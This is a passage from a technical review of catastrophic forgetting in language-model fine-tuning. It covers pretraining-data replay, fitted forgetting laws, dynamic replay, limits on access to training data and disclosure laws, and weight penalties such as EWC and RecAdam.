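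For papers from arXiv, the constants are A = 1523, B = 544, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. The worst case in the experiment is the smallest model with the largest target set, so N = 41 million and D = 30 million. Without replay, the middle term is

1523 × 30,000,000^0.30 / 41,000,000^0.74 ≈ 1523 × 175 / 430,000 ≈ 0.62 nats.

At p = 1%, B·p is 5.44, so the model forgets as if it were 1 + 5.44 = 6.44 times larger. This divides the forgetting term by 6.44^0.74, or about 4, which leaves 0.16 nats.

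D and N must be plain counts. Entering both in millions would give a rise of 270 nats, whereas guessing at random among the models' 32,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.4 nats. p must be a fraction, so 1% is entered as 0.01. The published exponents are rounded to two decimals, which could shift the results by up to a fifth because D and N are so large.

The same calculation for all five values of p gives:

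| Replay fraction p | Part that depends on p | Constant E | Total rise in source loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 0.5% | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

In this case, mixing in 1% of pretraining data removes about two thirds of the rise in loss, reducing it from 0.68 nats to 0.22. A rise of 0.68 nats roughly halves the probability that the model typically gives to the right token, and a rise of 0.22 nats still cuts it by a fifth. The paper's conclusion that 1% "helps mitigate" forgetting is therefore more accurate than the abstract's claim that it "prevents the model from forgetting the pretraining set".

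The formula gives almost the same 0.06 nats at p = 100%, when the model trains only on source text, so the target data is not really the cause of the constant E. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ended at a hundredth of its highest rate, which let the weights settle, and fine-tuning restarted at a thirtieth of that highest rate, which undid some of the settling. No amount of replay would fix this, though lowering the rate again at the end of fine-tuning might. They kept the rate constant because scheduling a decrease requires knowing in advance when training will stop.

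The claim that 1% replay prevents forgetting is closer to true for larger models, but they also forget less without replay. With 1.27 billion weights and the same 30 million tokens, the part of the loss that depends on p is only 0.05 nats without replay and 0.01 nats with 1% replay.

The benefit of 1% also depends heavily on the kind of text. These are the values for the smallest model with 30 million target tokens, leaving out E:

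| Target text | B | No replay | 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-style mathematics problems | 9135 | 1.76 | 0.06 |
| Program code | 1512 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| arXiv papers | 544 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Court opinions | 263 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| English Wikipedia | 287 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Replay helped most where fine-tuning did the most damage. When the model was fine-tuned on mathematics problems, which look least like web text, mixing in 1% pretraining data removed nearly all of a very large rise in pretraining loss. With Wikipedia, the rise was small, and the same 1% cut it in half.

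Inverting the fitted law gives the amount of replay that a given limit requires. In the arXiv case, keeping the part that depends on p below 0.10 nats takes about 2% replay, and each further halving of that part takes roughly two and a half times as much.

The law fits well, with an average error of 0.49% of the source loss, which would be about 0.015 nats for a loss of 3 nats. When Bethune and colleagues fitted it using only models of up to 334 million weights and target sets of up to 3 million tokens, it predicted the larger runs with an error of 0.83%. So a few runs on a small model can give a reasonable estimate for one several times larger.

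Little source text is needed. In one run with p = 1%, the smallest model reached its lowest target loss after about 1,800 steps, when it had seen around 600,000 source tokens, or a few novels' worth. Those tokens have to be varied, though. When Bethune and colleagues limited the source text to as little as 32,000 tokens, short runs were fine, but long runs repeated the same passages so often that the model memorised them and the source loss rose.

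### Longer training on a larger model

These results all come from small models and small target sets. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fixed replay fractions at a scale closer to commercial practice. Their main model was Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, for which NVIDIA has published pretraining data. They trained it further on about 5 billion tokens of legal text. Every run processed 12.4 billion tokens in total, so more replay meant fewer passes over the legal text.

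| Replay fraction | Rise in source loss | Average drop on benchmarks | Loss on legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.553 | 12.2 points | 0.972 |
| 10% | 0.125 | 6.7 points | 0.967 |
| 20% | 0.082 | 5.5 points | 0.970 |
| 50% | 0.024 | 3.6 points | 0.992 |

Here even 10% replay left the loss with a rise of 0.125 nats. Replay at that level removed 77% of the rise in loss but only 45% of the drop on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and languages, so tracking the loss alone would overstate the recovery.

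The law that Bethune and colleagues fitted to court opinions greatly underestimates the forgetting here. With 12 billion weights, 5 billion target tokens and no replay, it predicts that the loss will rise by about 0.09 nats, but the loss rose by 0.55. They never claimed that the law would extend this far. The target set is more than 150 times larger than their largest, and the learning rates and the amount of pretraining also differ, so it is unclear which difference caused the error. Mixing in 1% is a rule for fine-tuning on millions of tokens, and 10 to 20% is a more sensible starting point for billions.

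Replay did not raise the legal loss when it made up 20% or less of the training mix, even though it displaced legal text. At 50%, the legal loss was 0.02 higher. When Thede and colleagues repeated the experiment with German text, forgetting fell from 0.407 nats without replay to 0.122 at 17% replay and 0.077 at 32%, while the German loss rose slightly. They ran each setting once, so differences of a few thousandths mean little.

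Their own proposal sets the replay fraction during training. It gives every candidate example a score:

source example: loss now − loss before fine-tuning

target example: loss now − loss of a specialist model trained only on target data

The method scores each example based on how much the model has forgotten about it and how much the model still has to learn about it. At each step, it scores twice as many examples as fit in a batch and trains on the higher-scoring half. The model has forgotten nothing at the start, so the batches are nearly all target data. Source examples enter as the model begins to forget them, and they made up 19 to 32% of the batches by the end of training.

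On legal text, the method averaged 21% replay and left a rise of 0.071 nats. Thede and colleagues present this as 43% less forgetting than with 10% fixed replay, but that run used only half as much replay. Forgetting was 13% lower than in the fixed 20% run. The advantage was clearer on German, where the method used 24% replay and resulted in about as little forgetting as the 32% run, with a lower German loss.

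The method also changes which source text the model sees. A fixed mixture protects every kind of text to a similar degree, including kinds at no risk of being forgotten. In the German run, the method replayed the most vulnerable web text at up to 2.1 times its share of the source data and cut back on mathematics textbooks, which the model was retaining anyway. But when Thede and colleagues chose source examples by score and kept the replay fraction fixed, the results were about the same as with random source examples. Most of the gain came from letting source and target examples compete for the same places in the batch, which reduced forgetting substantially at the same average replay fraction.

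The method requires an extra forward pass over twice the batch at every step, plus a specialist model trained beforehand. For a single fine-tuning run, trying two or three fixed replay fractions is simpler and may take no more compute. The method makes more sense for adapting a large model, because a smaller one can select the batches. Thede and colleagues recorded the batches that the 12-billion-weight model selected for German and trained a 30-billion-weight model on them. The larger model forgot 0.076 nats, compared with 0.130 with 32% fixed replay.

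### Replay can also improve the target

As mentioned earlier, replay can also help the target task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) showed this in controlled experiments.

They pretrained models with 150 million weights on general web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction-following examples. They tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for plain fine-tuning first, so that replay had to beat a strong baseline. Then they added replay at fractions from 25% to 87.5% and measured only the loss on held-out target text.

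Some amount of replay improved that loss in all three domains. Kotha and Liang calculated that, to match the best replayed model, plain fine-tuning would need 1.87 times as many target tokens for instruction following (about 7.5 million instead of 4 million), 1.49 times as many for mathematics and 1.09 times as many for code.

The compute accounting matters here. Every run processed 4 billion tokens in total, and Kotha and Liang paid for the replay steps by shortening pretraining. Replay therefore moved some general text from before the target data to alongside it, at no extra cost. Someone who starts from a finished model can't take steps back from its pretraining. To keep the same number of steps on target data with replay fraction ρ, they need

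1 / (1 − ρ)

times as many fine-tuning steps. That is 1% more at ρ = 1%, but twice as many at 50% and four times as many at 75%. Kotha and Liang consider this acceptable because fine-tuning is usually short of data and not of compute.

This also explains most of the apparent conflict with the legal-text results. Thede and colleagues held the number of training tokens fixed, so using half of them for replay halved the training on the target. Bethune and colleagues never used more than 5% replay, and found that it barely changed the target loss, apart from small gains when target data was scarce. Protecting performance on the source while training on a small target set takes a few per cent replay, while the gains that Kotha and Liang found come from much larger fractions.

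Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replaying web text might help a model learn mathematics, but don't settle on either. The first is that replay softens the jump in loss during the first few steps of fine-tuning, or gives the model more time to recover from it. The second is that replay reduces overfitting. They built a linear model with 400 weights, in which the target task differs slightly from the source. Fitted to fewer than 400 noisy target examples, the model can end up worse than guessing, and adding source examples prevents much of this. A penalty on large weights works even better in the linear model, but in the real networks the equivalent penalty, weight decay, made little difference and did worse than replay.

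Kotha and Liang also report gains for models with 8 billion weights, though with public text standing in for the source data.

### Showing the model target data earlier

A developer who controls pretraining has another option, which is to put some of the target data there. Kotha and Liang tested this with a single learning-rate schedule that ran through both stages. Relative to a baseline with all the target data at the end and no replay, the gains in data efficiency were:

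| Target data | Replay only | Replay and earlier target data |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2.06× | 4.80× |
| Mathematics | 1.85× | 2.49× |
| Code | 1.53× | 1.53× |

Replay helps less when the model has already seen the target data in pretraining. When 75% of the code examples went into pretraining, replay in the second stage no longer helped and sometimes hurt. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models with 1 billion weights in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. After pretraining that included target data, replay alone did little to help the target skill survive later training, though it often slightly improved loss on general web text. Combining replay with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, worked best.

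Most people who fine-tune a model can't change its pretraining, but they could still benefit if developers released an earlier checkpoint. Kotha and Liang ask developers to publish the one from just before the learning rate drops for the last time. Their single-schedule baseline was already 2.8 to 9.9 times as data-efficient as standard fine-tuning, which they attribute to not restarting the learning rate and the optimiser's running averages. This explanation fits with the constant E in the law for forgetting, which also came from restarting the learning rate after it had dropped.

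### Where a few per cent falls short

Replay protects the abilities that the replayed data exercises. *CapTrack* (Thede and others, 2026), a study of forgetting, compared post-training on legal data with and without general replay data. Replay reduced forgetting for some abilities but increased it for others, mostly in how the models behaved and whether they kept to required formats. General text contains few examples of a chat model's habits, so it is not surprising that replaying it did little to preserve them.

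The amount of replay can also be too small to offset harsh later training. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained a 9-billion-weight model on 579 of its own worked solutions to mathematics problems, about eight times each. The training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. The model then solved 95.4% of the test problems, but this ability was fragile when further training on unrelated data changed the same adapter.

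Sheikh replaced two of the 32 examples in each later batch (6.25%) with the old solutions, so the source data was reasoning examples rather than pretraining text. In a gentle stage of 60 updates on everyday instructions, the model without replay lost 13.1 points more than a comparison model that had seen each of its solutions only once. With replay, the difference was 1.1 points, which is within the noise.

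Two harsher stages ran for only 20 updates, but at three times the learning rate. Training on everyday instructions reduced accuracy to 59.3% without replay and 91.5% with it. Training on puzzles whose example answers contained no reasoning reduced it to 22.5% without replay and 55.8% with it. Sheikh had predicted that replay would at least halve the drop in accuracy in both stages. It did so in the first but fell slightly short in the second.

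The exact sizes are uncertain because the damage without replay varied almost fivefold between repeats of the experiment, but the order makes sense. The puzzles trained the model to answer without reasoning, which directly contradicts the old solutions, and two examples in 32 could not outweigh the other 30. A lower learning rate is easier to try first, since the same 6.25% was enough at the lower rate on the everyday instructions.

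## Why the pretraining data usually cannot be used

In the replay experiments so far, researchers had the source data, either because they had trained the models themselves or because the developer had published it. Most people who fine-tune a model don't have it. Chen and colleagues gave the usual explanation in 2020, that pretraining data is "often inaccessible or too large". These problems are very different, because anyone can sample a corpus that is too large, but not one that its owner keeps secret.

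### Size

Take a model with 8 billion weights and a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a realistic size for recent models. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two to compute the prediction and four to compute the gradient. One full pass over the corpus therefore takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations.

Replay needs far less. With 1% replay, one pass over 30 million target tokens adds about 300,000 source tokens, which take

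6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁵) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations.

The replayed sample is 50 million times smaller than the full corpus. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 57 years for a full pass over the corpus and 36 seconds for the replay. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the corpus takes up 60 terabytes and the sample about one megabyte. Even the 12-billion-token run on legal text, with 20% replay, used about 2.5 billion source tokens, or one six-thousandth of a corpus this size.

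The size of the pretraining corpus is an obstacle when a method has to process all of it. For example, computing the model's loss on every document to find the most useful ones would take about a third as many operations as the full training pass.

A representative sample can also be hard to draw. Developers often store a corpus as thousands of files sorted by source or date, so the first few files may contain only one kind of text. Even a random sample may contain too little rare material. A language that makes up 0.01% of the corpus would contribute about 30 tokens to a sample of 300,000. Taking a fixed amount from each language or subject solves this, but only if the corpus is already labelled.

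Kumar and colleagues make the stronger argument that a set of real examples would have to span nearly the whole pretraining distribution to protect general capability, because nobody knows in advance which ability a training run will damage. They conclude that this is infeasible, since nobody "curates, licenses, and replays pretraining-scale data" for every run.

The argument is strong for people who have to assemble their own examples, because they have to guess which abilities need protecting, and the curated set in that study missed questions about diagrams. The argument is weaker for someone who has the original corpus, because a random sample covers the common abilities without anyone having to list them. The main problem is therefore getting access to the pretraining data.

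### Which developers publish their data

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria about pretraining, such as whether the developer says where the data came from. They classed 27 releases as open weights, with little else available, and 14 as reproducible, meaning the developer also provides training code and substantial access to the data or to information for recreating it.

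These are the newest releases they checked from some of the best-known families:

| Release | Developer | Criteria met, out of 24 | Replicable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 8 | No |
| Falcon-H1 | Technology Innovation Institute | 6 | No |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | 5 | No |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 4 | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 3 | No |
| Ministral 3 | Mistral | 3 | No |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 3 | No |
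| OLMo 3 | Ai2 | 17 | Yes |
| Marin 32B | Marin | 16 | Yes |
| Apertus | Swiss public consortium | 15 | Yes |
| K2 V2 | LLM360 | 15 | Yes |

(LLM360's K2 is unrelated to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.)

Developers disclosed the size of the corpus for 23 of the 27 open-weight releases, but its split between languages for only two and its main public datasets for only one. A user typically knows how many trillion tokens the model was trained on but very little about what they were.

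Developers often disclose less about later releases. Islam and Zaman made 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family, and the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta's report on the first Llama listed its data sources and how much Meta sampled from each, which is what someone building a replay mixture needs, but the reports on later versions describe the data only broadly. Using the old list for a newer Llama would be risky because Meta may have changed its sources.

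The scores measure documentation, so they are only a rough guide to what people can download. None of the 41 releases met the criterion on outside access to the data, even though the reproducible group includes models with public corpora. The sample also leaves out some important models, such as Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-weight model from NVIDIA. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes all the model's pretraining and post-training datasets as publicly disclosed. Drayson replayed some of the original data when adapting the model.

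Fully open models are still exceptions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of sixteen notable open releases includes the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Even so, eight of the ten most used models on the routing service OpenRouter in August 2026, measured by tokens, were open-weight. A model with published data is worth considering for someone who has not yet chosen one, but this may mean giving up the model that does best on the target task.

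*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition, scores companies instead of releases. It rated 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since 55 of the indicators were new and some of the old ones had become stricter. But some companies did withdraw information. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ operations, close to the full pass calculated above) but not in 2025.

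Among companies with open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Some of the most popular models for fine-tuning come from the low-scoring companies.

Documentation can also get lost when one model is built on another. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector use, found that only 7 of 39 models had full documentation of how their data was curated, and noted that fine-tuned models may keep a base model's functions without its documentation. Someone who fine-tunes a community version of Llama therefore has two unknown sets of training data, Meta's and whatever the community developer added.

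### What disclosure laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including those with open weights, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover every stage of training, from pretraining to alignment. Developers must name the large public datasets they used, describe their web crawlers and the period of collection, and list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from each. Small companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000.

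The developer doesn't have to give the exact mix of sources, identify individual works or describe licensed data in any detail. It reports the amount of data only within one of three very broad ranges. A summary like this could help someone choose stand-in data for replay by showing which public datasets to download, but it wouldn't show how much of each to use or which pages passed the developer's filters.

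Few summaries appeared in the first months. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found five by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. The duty already applied to new models, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Since then, the office has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025, so many of these may still be months away.

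A company that modifies a model substantially enough can become the provider under the Act. It must then summarise the content it used for the modification, which would presumably include replayed text.

California has had a similar law since January 2026. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) finds the first disclosures vague. OpenAI's, for example, lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labelled data and user data, which would describe almost any commercial model. xAI has challenged the law, arguing in part that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. A federal court denied the challenge in March, and xAI is appealing.

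For replay, a small random sample of the training text would be more useful than any of these summaries. A million tokens would be more than enough for the 30-million-token run above. But publishing the sample would expose the mix that developers want to protect. If a source made up 20% of the documents, an outsider could estimate that share to within about 2.5 percentage points from a sample of 1,000 documents. The sample would also contain other people's writing, which the developer may have no right to publish.

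### Copyright, privacy and decay

Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to say little about their training data, and Orr says they have encouraged developers to be opaque. Anthropic settled one case brought by book authors, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. The judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not. So acquiring and storing text can be unlawful even where the law allows training on it, and publishing a corpus for others to replay adds the legal risk of distributing it.

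More disclosure wouldn't solve this. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a European Parliament report that calls for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training, which would be much more detailed than the current summary. Someone fine-tuning a model would then know which books to look for, but would still need permission or a legal exception to copy them. Court orders don't necessarily make the data available either. In one case against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to disclose logs of the model's outputs, not its training data.

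Licences and privacy limit what even willing developers can release. A publisher that sells the right to train on its archive may not have agreed to let the developer share it. Developers also commonly train on conversations with users, and releasing these would expose private information. Web text contains personal data too, and models can reproduce passages they have memorised. Under the European Commission's notice, the provider remains responsible for collecting and processing data lawfully, so downloading a public corpus does not by itself establish that using it is lawful. This matters most for companies, which should check a dataset's licence and how it handles personal data before using it for replay.

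Published data can also become unavailable. The Pile, the public collection that supplied the target texts for the experiments on the law for forgetting, originally included Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 pirated books. The Pile's host removed Books3 in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Pythia, one of the 14 reproducible releases, was trained on The Pile, so replaying a representative sample of its pretraining data would now require books that the host has withdrawn.

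Some datasets contain only links, and the linked pages can change or go offline. LAION took down LAION-5B, a list of links to more than 5 billion images, in late 2023 after Stanford researchers found that it included links to suspected child abuse images. LAION published a cleaned version in 2024, but by then some of the original links no longer worked.

Archived web pages, such as Common Crawl's, avoid dead links, but Islam and Zaman point out that naming Common Crawl does not show which pages a developer selected or how it processed them. Because replay needs so little text, the practical solution is to save a fixed sample when starting a project, if its licence permits, and record the dataset's version.

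### A chat model has more than one source

Even the complete pretraining corpus would cover only part of what a chat model has learned. Developers usually add several kinds of data after pretraining:

| Source | What it contains | What replay would need |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Web pages, books, code | A sample of the text |
| Instructions | Requests with example answers | The requests and answers |
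| Preference data | Pairs of answers, with the better one marked | The pairs and the loss used to learn from them |
| Reinforcement learning tasks | Problems and a way to score answers | The problems, the scorer and fresh answers from the model |
| Safety examples | Dangerous requests with refusals, and similar harmless ones with useful answers | The examples, including the harmless ones |

A public web corpus can substitute for the data in the first row. Public instruction datasets can partly cover the second, but the scorers used in reinforcement learning are often programs or models that the developer keeps private. A base model with published pretraining data can also have a chat version whose later training data is secret. Islam and Zaman's audit covers only pretraining, so a high score doesn't show that the later training data is public.

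Replaying only pretraining text could undo some of the later training. Suppose the pretraining loss for a weight w is ½w², so pretraining leaves w at 0. Instruction training then moves it to 1. If the new target task doesn't depend on w, plain fine-tuning leaves it at 1. Adding pretraining text to the loss pulls w back towards 0, which erases what the model learned from instruction training. The source gradient was zero at the start of the earlier worked examples, but it isn't zero here because instruction training has moved the chat model away from the minimum of the pretraining loss.

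The effect is probably weaker in a real model, because web pages look so unlike conversations that the model can treat them differently. But it could help explain why general replay made some kinds of forgetting worse in *CapTrack*. OpenAI could safely mix pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning because the objective still included the reward for good answers.

Someone fine-tuning a chat model should therefore replay conversations as well as documents. Drayson, for instance, included replay data for chat, instruction following and reasoning. The original model could switch between answering with and without written-out reasoning, so the data included examples of both.

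### Adding languages without the original text

*Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (Owodunni and Kumar, 2025) studies the case where someone has the weights and plenty of target data but no source data. Owodunni and Kumar added Swahili, Galician and Urdu, one at a time, to Llama 3.1 8B, which officially supports eight languages. They trained on about 1.2 billion tokens of public web text in each new language, then tested the model on the old languages as well as the new one, using machine translation when a test wasn't available in a language.

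One test asks which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of a third, so guessing gives 50%. These are the scores after training on Swahili:

| Method | English | Spanish | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.0 | 81.4 | 57.6 | 55.0 |
| Training all weights | 72.0 | 57.4 | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| LoRA adapters in all layers | 88.0 | 70.6 | 56.6 | 66.2 |
| LoRA adapters in selected layers | 87.0 | 69.6 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

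Training all the weights raised the Swahili score by about 12 points but lowered English by 15 and Spanish by 24. On another test, with three possible answers, Hindi fell from 49.0% to 34.2%, close to guessing. Training LoRA adapters improved Swahili nearly as much and protected English, but Spanish still fell by more than 10 points, so testing only English would have missed most of the remaining damage. Owodunni and Kumar's own method, in the last row, caused less forgetting than ordinary LoRA on average across their tests, although it shows no clear advantage here.

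The original instruction data was missing too. Meta releases both a base model and a chat model, so Owodunni and Kumar trained the base model on a new language and added part of the change to the chat model's weights:

new chat model = old chat model + 0.7 × (adapted base model − original base model)

Accuracy on a sentence-comparison test rose in all three new languages, while accuracy on school mathematics rose in Swahili and Urdu but fell in Galician.

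Owodunni and Kumar rule out replay partly because the original data is unavailable, and partly because replaying every language could become too expensive for models that support many. Gemma 3, for example, was trained on text in over 140 languages. But the amount of training that replay adds depends on the replay fraction, so adding languages only means fewer tokens for each. With 10% replay, a run on 1.2 billion Swahili tokens would include another 133 million tokens of old languages. That is nearly 17 million for each of Llama's eight languages, and public text in all eight is easy to find.

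The experiment didn't compare its methods with replay of such text, so it shows how much a model can forget without replay but not whether replay was impractical. Missing information about the original data mix is a more serious problem. A user can replay equal amounts of text in each of the eight supported languages, but may never find out which other languages the model learned in pretraining and could now forget.

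### What is possible at each level of access

When a user has both the pretraining data and the weights, ordinary replay is the natural starting point. The user can also measure the source loss directly. Often only some of the data is public, and then it makes sense to replay that part and treat the rest as missing.

Most users of open models have only the weights. They can still run the original model, change the loss and choose which weights to train, which allows several substitutes for the source data:

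- a penalty on changes to the weights, although the Fisher information that would show which weights matter is usually unpublished
- replay of public text or of text generated by the original model
- a penalty on changes in the model's predictions for fixed inputs
- training methods that disturb the model less, such as LoRA adapters or a lower learning rate

Chen and colleagues' RecAdam optimiser and Kumar and colleagues' random-token method both work at this level. Users can also keep the original weights and send only target-task requests to the fine-tuned model, which avoids much of the problem if those requests are easy to tell apart from others.

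Users of a fine-tuning service have fewer options. They typically upload example conversations and choose a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data, but can't see the weights or add a penalty to the loss. They can still use replay, because it only changes the training examples. If the service's terms allow it, they can collect the original model's answers to a wide range of prompts and mix them into the upload. They have to measure forgetting with benchmarks because they can't compute the source loss. The company running the service may well have the pretraining data, and could make it 1% of the training mix for about 1% more computing, without showing it to anyone.

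## Replacing the data with a penalty on changes to the weights

Someone who has only a model's weights can't compute the source loss, but may be able to approximate it. Pretraining left the weights where the source loss was low, so a penalty that grows as they move away from their pretrained values could replace the source loss in joint training. The difficulty is deciding how strongly to penalise each weight.

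Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs some source data to set a separate penalty on changes to each weight. RecAdam, the optimiser that Chen and colleagues published in 2020, doesn't need source data because it penalises changes to all weights equally.

### From the source loss to a penalty

Chen and colleagues derive both penalties from the same starting point. They write the source loss as a negative log posterior:

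Loss_S = −log p(w | source data)

Here p(w | source data) measures how plausible the weights w are, given the source data. By Bayes' rule, Loss_S equals the following, up to a constant:

−log p(source data | w) − log p(w)

The first term is the model's prediction loss, summed over all the source data. The second expresses any prior preference among weights, such as a preference for small ones.

Now suppose that pretraining ended at a minimum of this loss, w*. The slope there is zero, so the curvature determines how fast the loss rises nearby:

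Loss_S ≈ constant + ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij (w_i − w_i*)(w_j − w_j*)

H_ij measures how quickly the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. Statisticians call the formula the Laplace approximation. Anyone who knew H could train on the target task and this formula together, without the source data. But H has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 10¹⁶ entries for BERT-base, which has 110 million weights.

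EWC therefore simplifies H. It drops the prior, ignores every pair of different weights, and estimates the remaining entries from the Fisher information of each weight:

F_i = average over source examples of (∂ log p(example) / ∂w_i)²

penalty = ½ N Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

N is the number of source examples. In practice, users replace it with a strength that they tune.

RecAdam goes one step further and assumes that F_i is the same for every weight. If F is the shared value and γ = NF, the penalty becomes

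½ γ Σ (w_i − w_i*)²

This needs only the pretrained weights. Xuhong Li, Yves Grandvalet and Franck Davoine had already proposed a uniform penalty of this kind for image networks in 2018, called L2-SP (SP for "starting point"). RecAdam adds the derivation, a schedule that phases the penalty out, and a different way of applying it.

Ordinary weight decay looks similar but pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their pretrained values. Kumar and colleagues say that removing it modestly improved retention, but in six of their nine comparisons using the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, the run with weight decay dropped less on its worst benchmark.

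### Why EWC needs source data

The Fisher formula squares each example's gradient before averaging. At the end of pretraining, the average gradient is close to zero because some examples push a weight up and others push it down. The squares don't cancel, so a weight that many examples push hard in either direction gets a high Fisher value.

In the worked example with two weights, a and b, suppose the model's output is a·x + b·y and the correct answers vary randomly around the pretrained model's output with a variance of 1. For each source example, the gradient for a is the error times x. The gradients average zero because the errors do, but the average squared gradient is the average of x². If x² averages 10 and y² averages 0.1, the Fisher values are 10 and 0.1. When x and y are uncorrelated, these are exactly the coefficients in the source loss, ½(10a² + 0.1b²).

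In this example, the Fisher values 10 and 0.1 can't be computed from the pretrained weights (0, 0) alone. Computing them requires running source examples through the model and calculating their gradients. This is only necessary once. Fine-tuning then needs the Fisher values and the original weights, but no source text.

The calculation can be slow because it needs a separate gradient for each example. In *An Empirical Investigation Towards Efficient Multi-Domain Language Model Pre-training*, Arumae, Sun and Bhatia (2020) report that computing gradients for a million text segments took about five days on one V100 processor. At that rate, the 42,000 segments in their smallest sample would take about five hours.

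A developer could compute the Fisher values and publish them without releasing the text, which would avoid some of the copyright and secrecy problems. The file would hold one number per weight, so for a model with 8 billion weights it would take up 32 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The values would apply only to the checkpoint used to compute them.

Without such a file, a user needs public text or some other substitute to estimate the Fisher values. But a user who has suitable text could also replay it. Compared with replay, EWC has the advantage of adding no extra text to each training step, but it relies on an approximation.

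Another problem is that EWC protects nothing if the model fits its source examples perfectly, because the errors, and therefore the squared gradients, are all zero. Sampling answers from the model's own predictions, instead of using those in the data, avoids this.

### Both penalties in the two-weight example

In the worked example, EWC's penalty is the source loss itself, so training with equal weight on the penalty and the target loss gives the same solution as joint training at λ = ½.

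The uniform penalty is ½γ(a² + b²). It treats a and b alike, and so does the target loss, so the two weights always stay equal. These are the results, with γ chosen to match EWC first on the target loss and then on the source loss:

| Method | a | b | Source loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.26 | 0 |
| EWC | 0.009 | 0.901 | 0.041 | 0.004 |
| Uniform penalty, γ = 0.2 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 1.05 | 0.004 |
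| Uniform penalty, γ = 9.1 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.336 |

At the same target loss, the source loss is 25 times higher with the uniform penalty than with EWC. The uniform penalty can match EWC's protection of the source task only by losing most of the improvement on the target task, where the loss was 0.5 before training.

The uniform penalty here shortens the update without changing its direction, so stopping fine-tuning early would give exactly the same weights. In a real network, the penalty and early stopping aren't identical, but a uniform penalty still doesn't account for which weights the source task depends on.

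Replaying pretraining text to a chat model can undo its instruction training. Both penalties avoid this because they discourage moving away from the chat model's own weights.

### Where the approximation breaks down

The worked example is unusually favourable to EWC because a and b don't interact. If the source loss were 5(a + b)², moving both weights to 0.5 would raise it to 5, but EWC would estimate only 2.5 because it estimates the effect of each move separately and adds the two. If the source loss were 5(a − b)², the same move would not raise it, but EWC would still estimate 2.5.

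The source loss in the example is also exactly quadratic, so its curvature is the same everywhere. Add a term that is negligible near the starting point but grows quickly:

source loss = ½(10a² + 0.1b²) + 3b⁴

The curvature at (0, 0) hasn't changed, so a penalty based on it still directs the update into b and ends at (0.009, 0.90). The source loss there is now 2.02, compared with 1.45 at (0.5, 0.5), where fine-tuning with no penalty ends. EWC has made forgetting worse because b was safe to change at the start but not later. In joint training, the rising source loss would stop b at about 0.36.

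Recomputing the Fisher values during training would help, but would require source data again each time.

### How RecAdam applies its penalty

RecAdam combines the uniform penalty with the shifting balance λ(t) described earlier. The penalty has weight 1 − λ(t), so it fades around step t₀.

It also changes how the optimiser handles the penalty. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of that weight's recent gradient sizes. If the penalty were simply part of the loss, Adam would rescale it too, and weights with large target gradients would feel a weaker pull towards their pretrained values. RecAdam applies the pull separately:

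new w = old w − η · [λ(t) · α · (Adam's step direction) + (1 − λ(t)) · γ · (old w − w*)]

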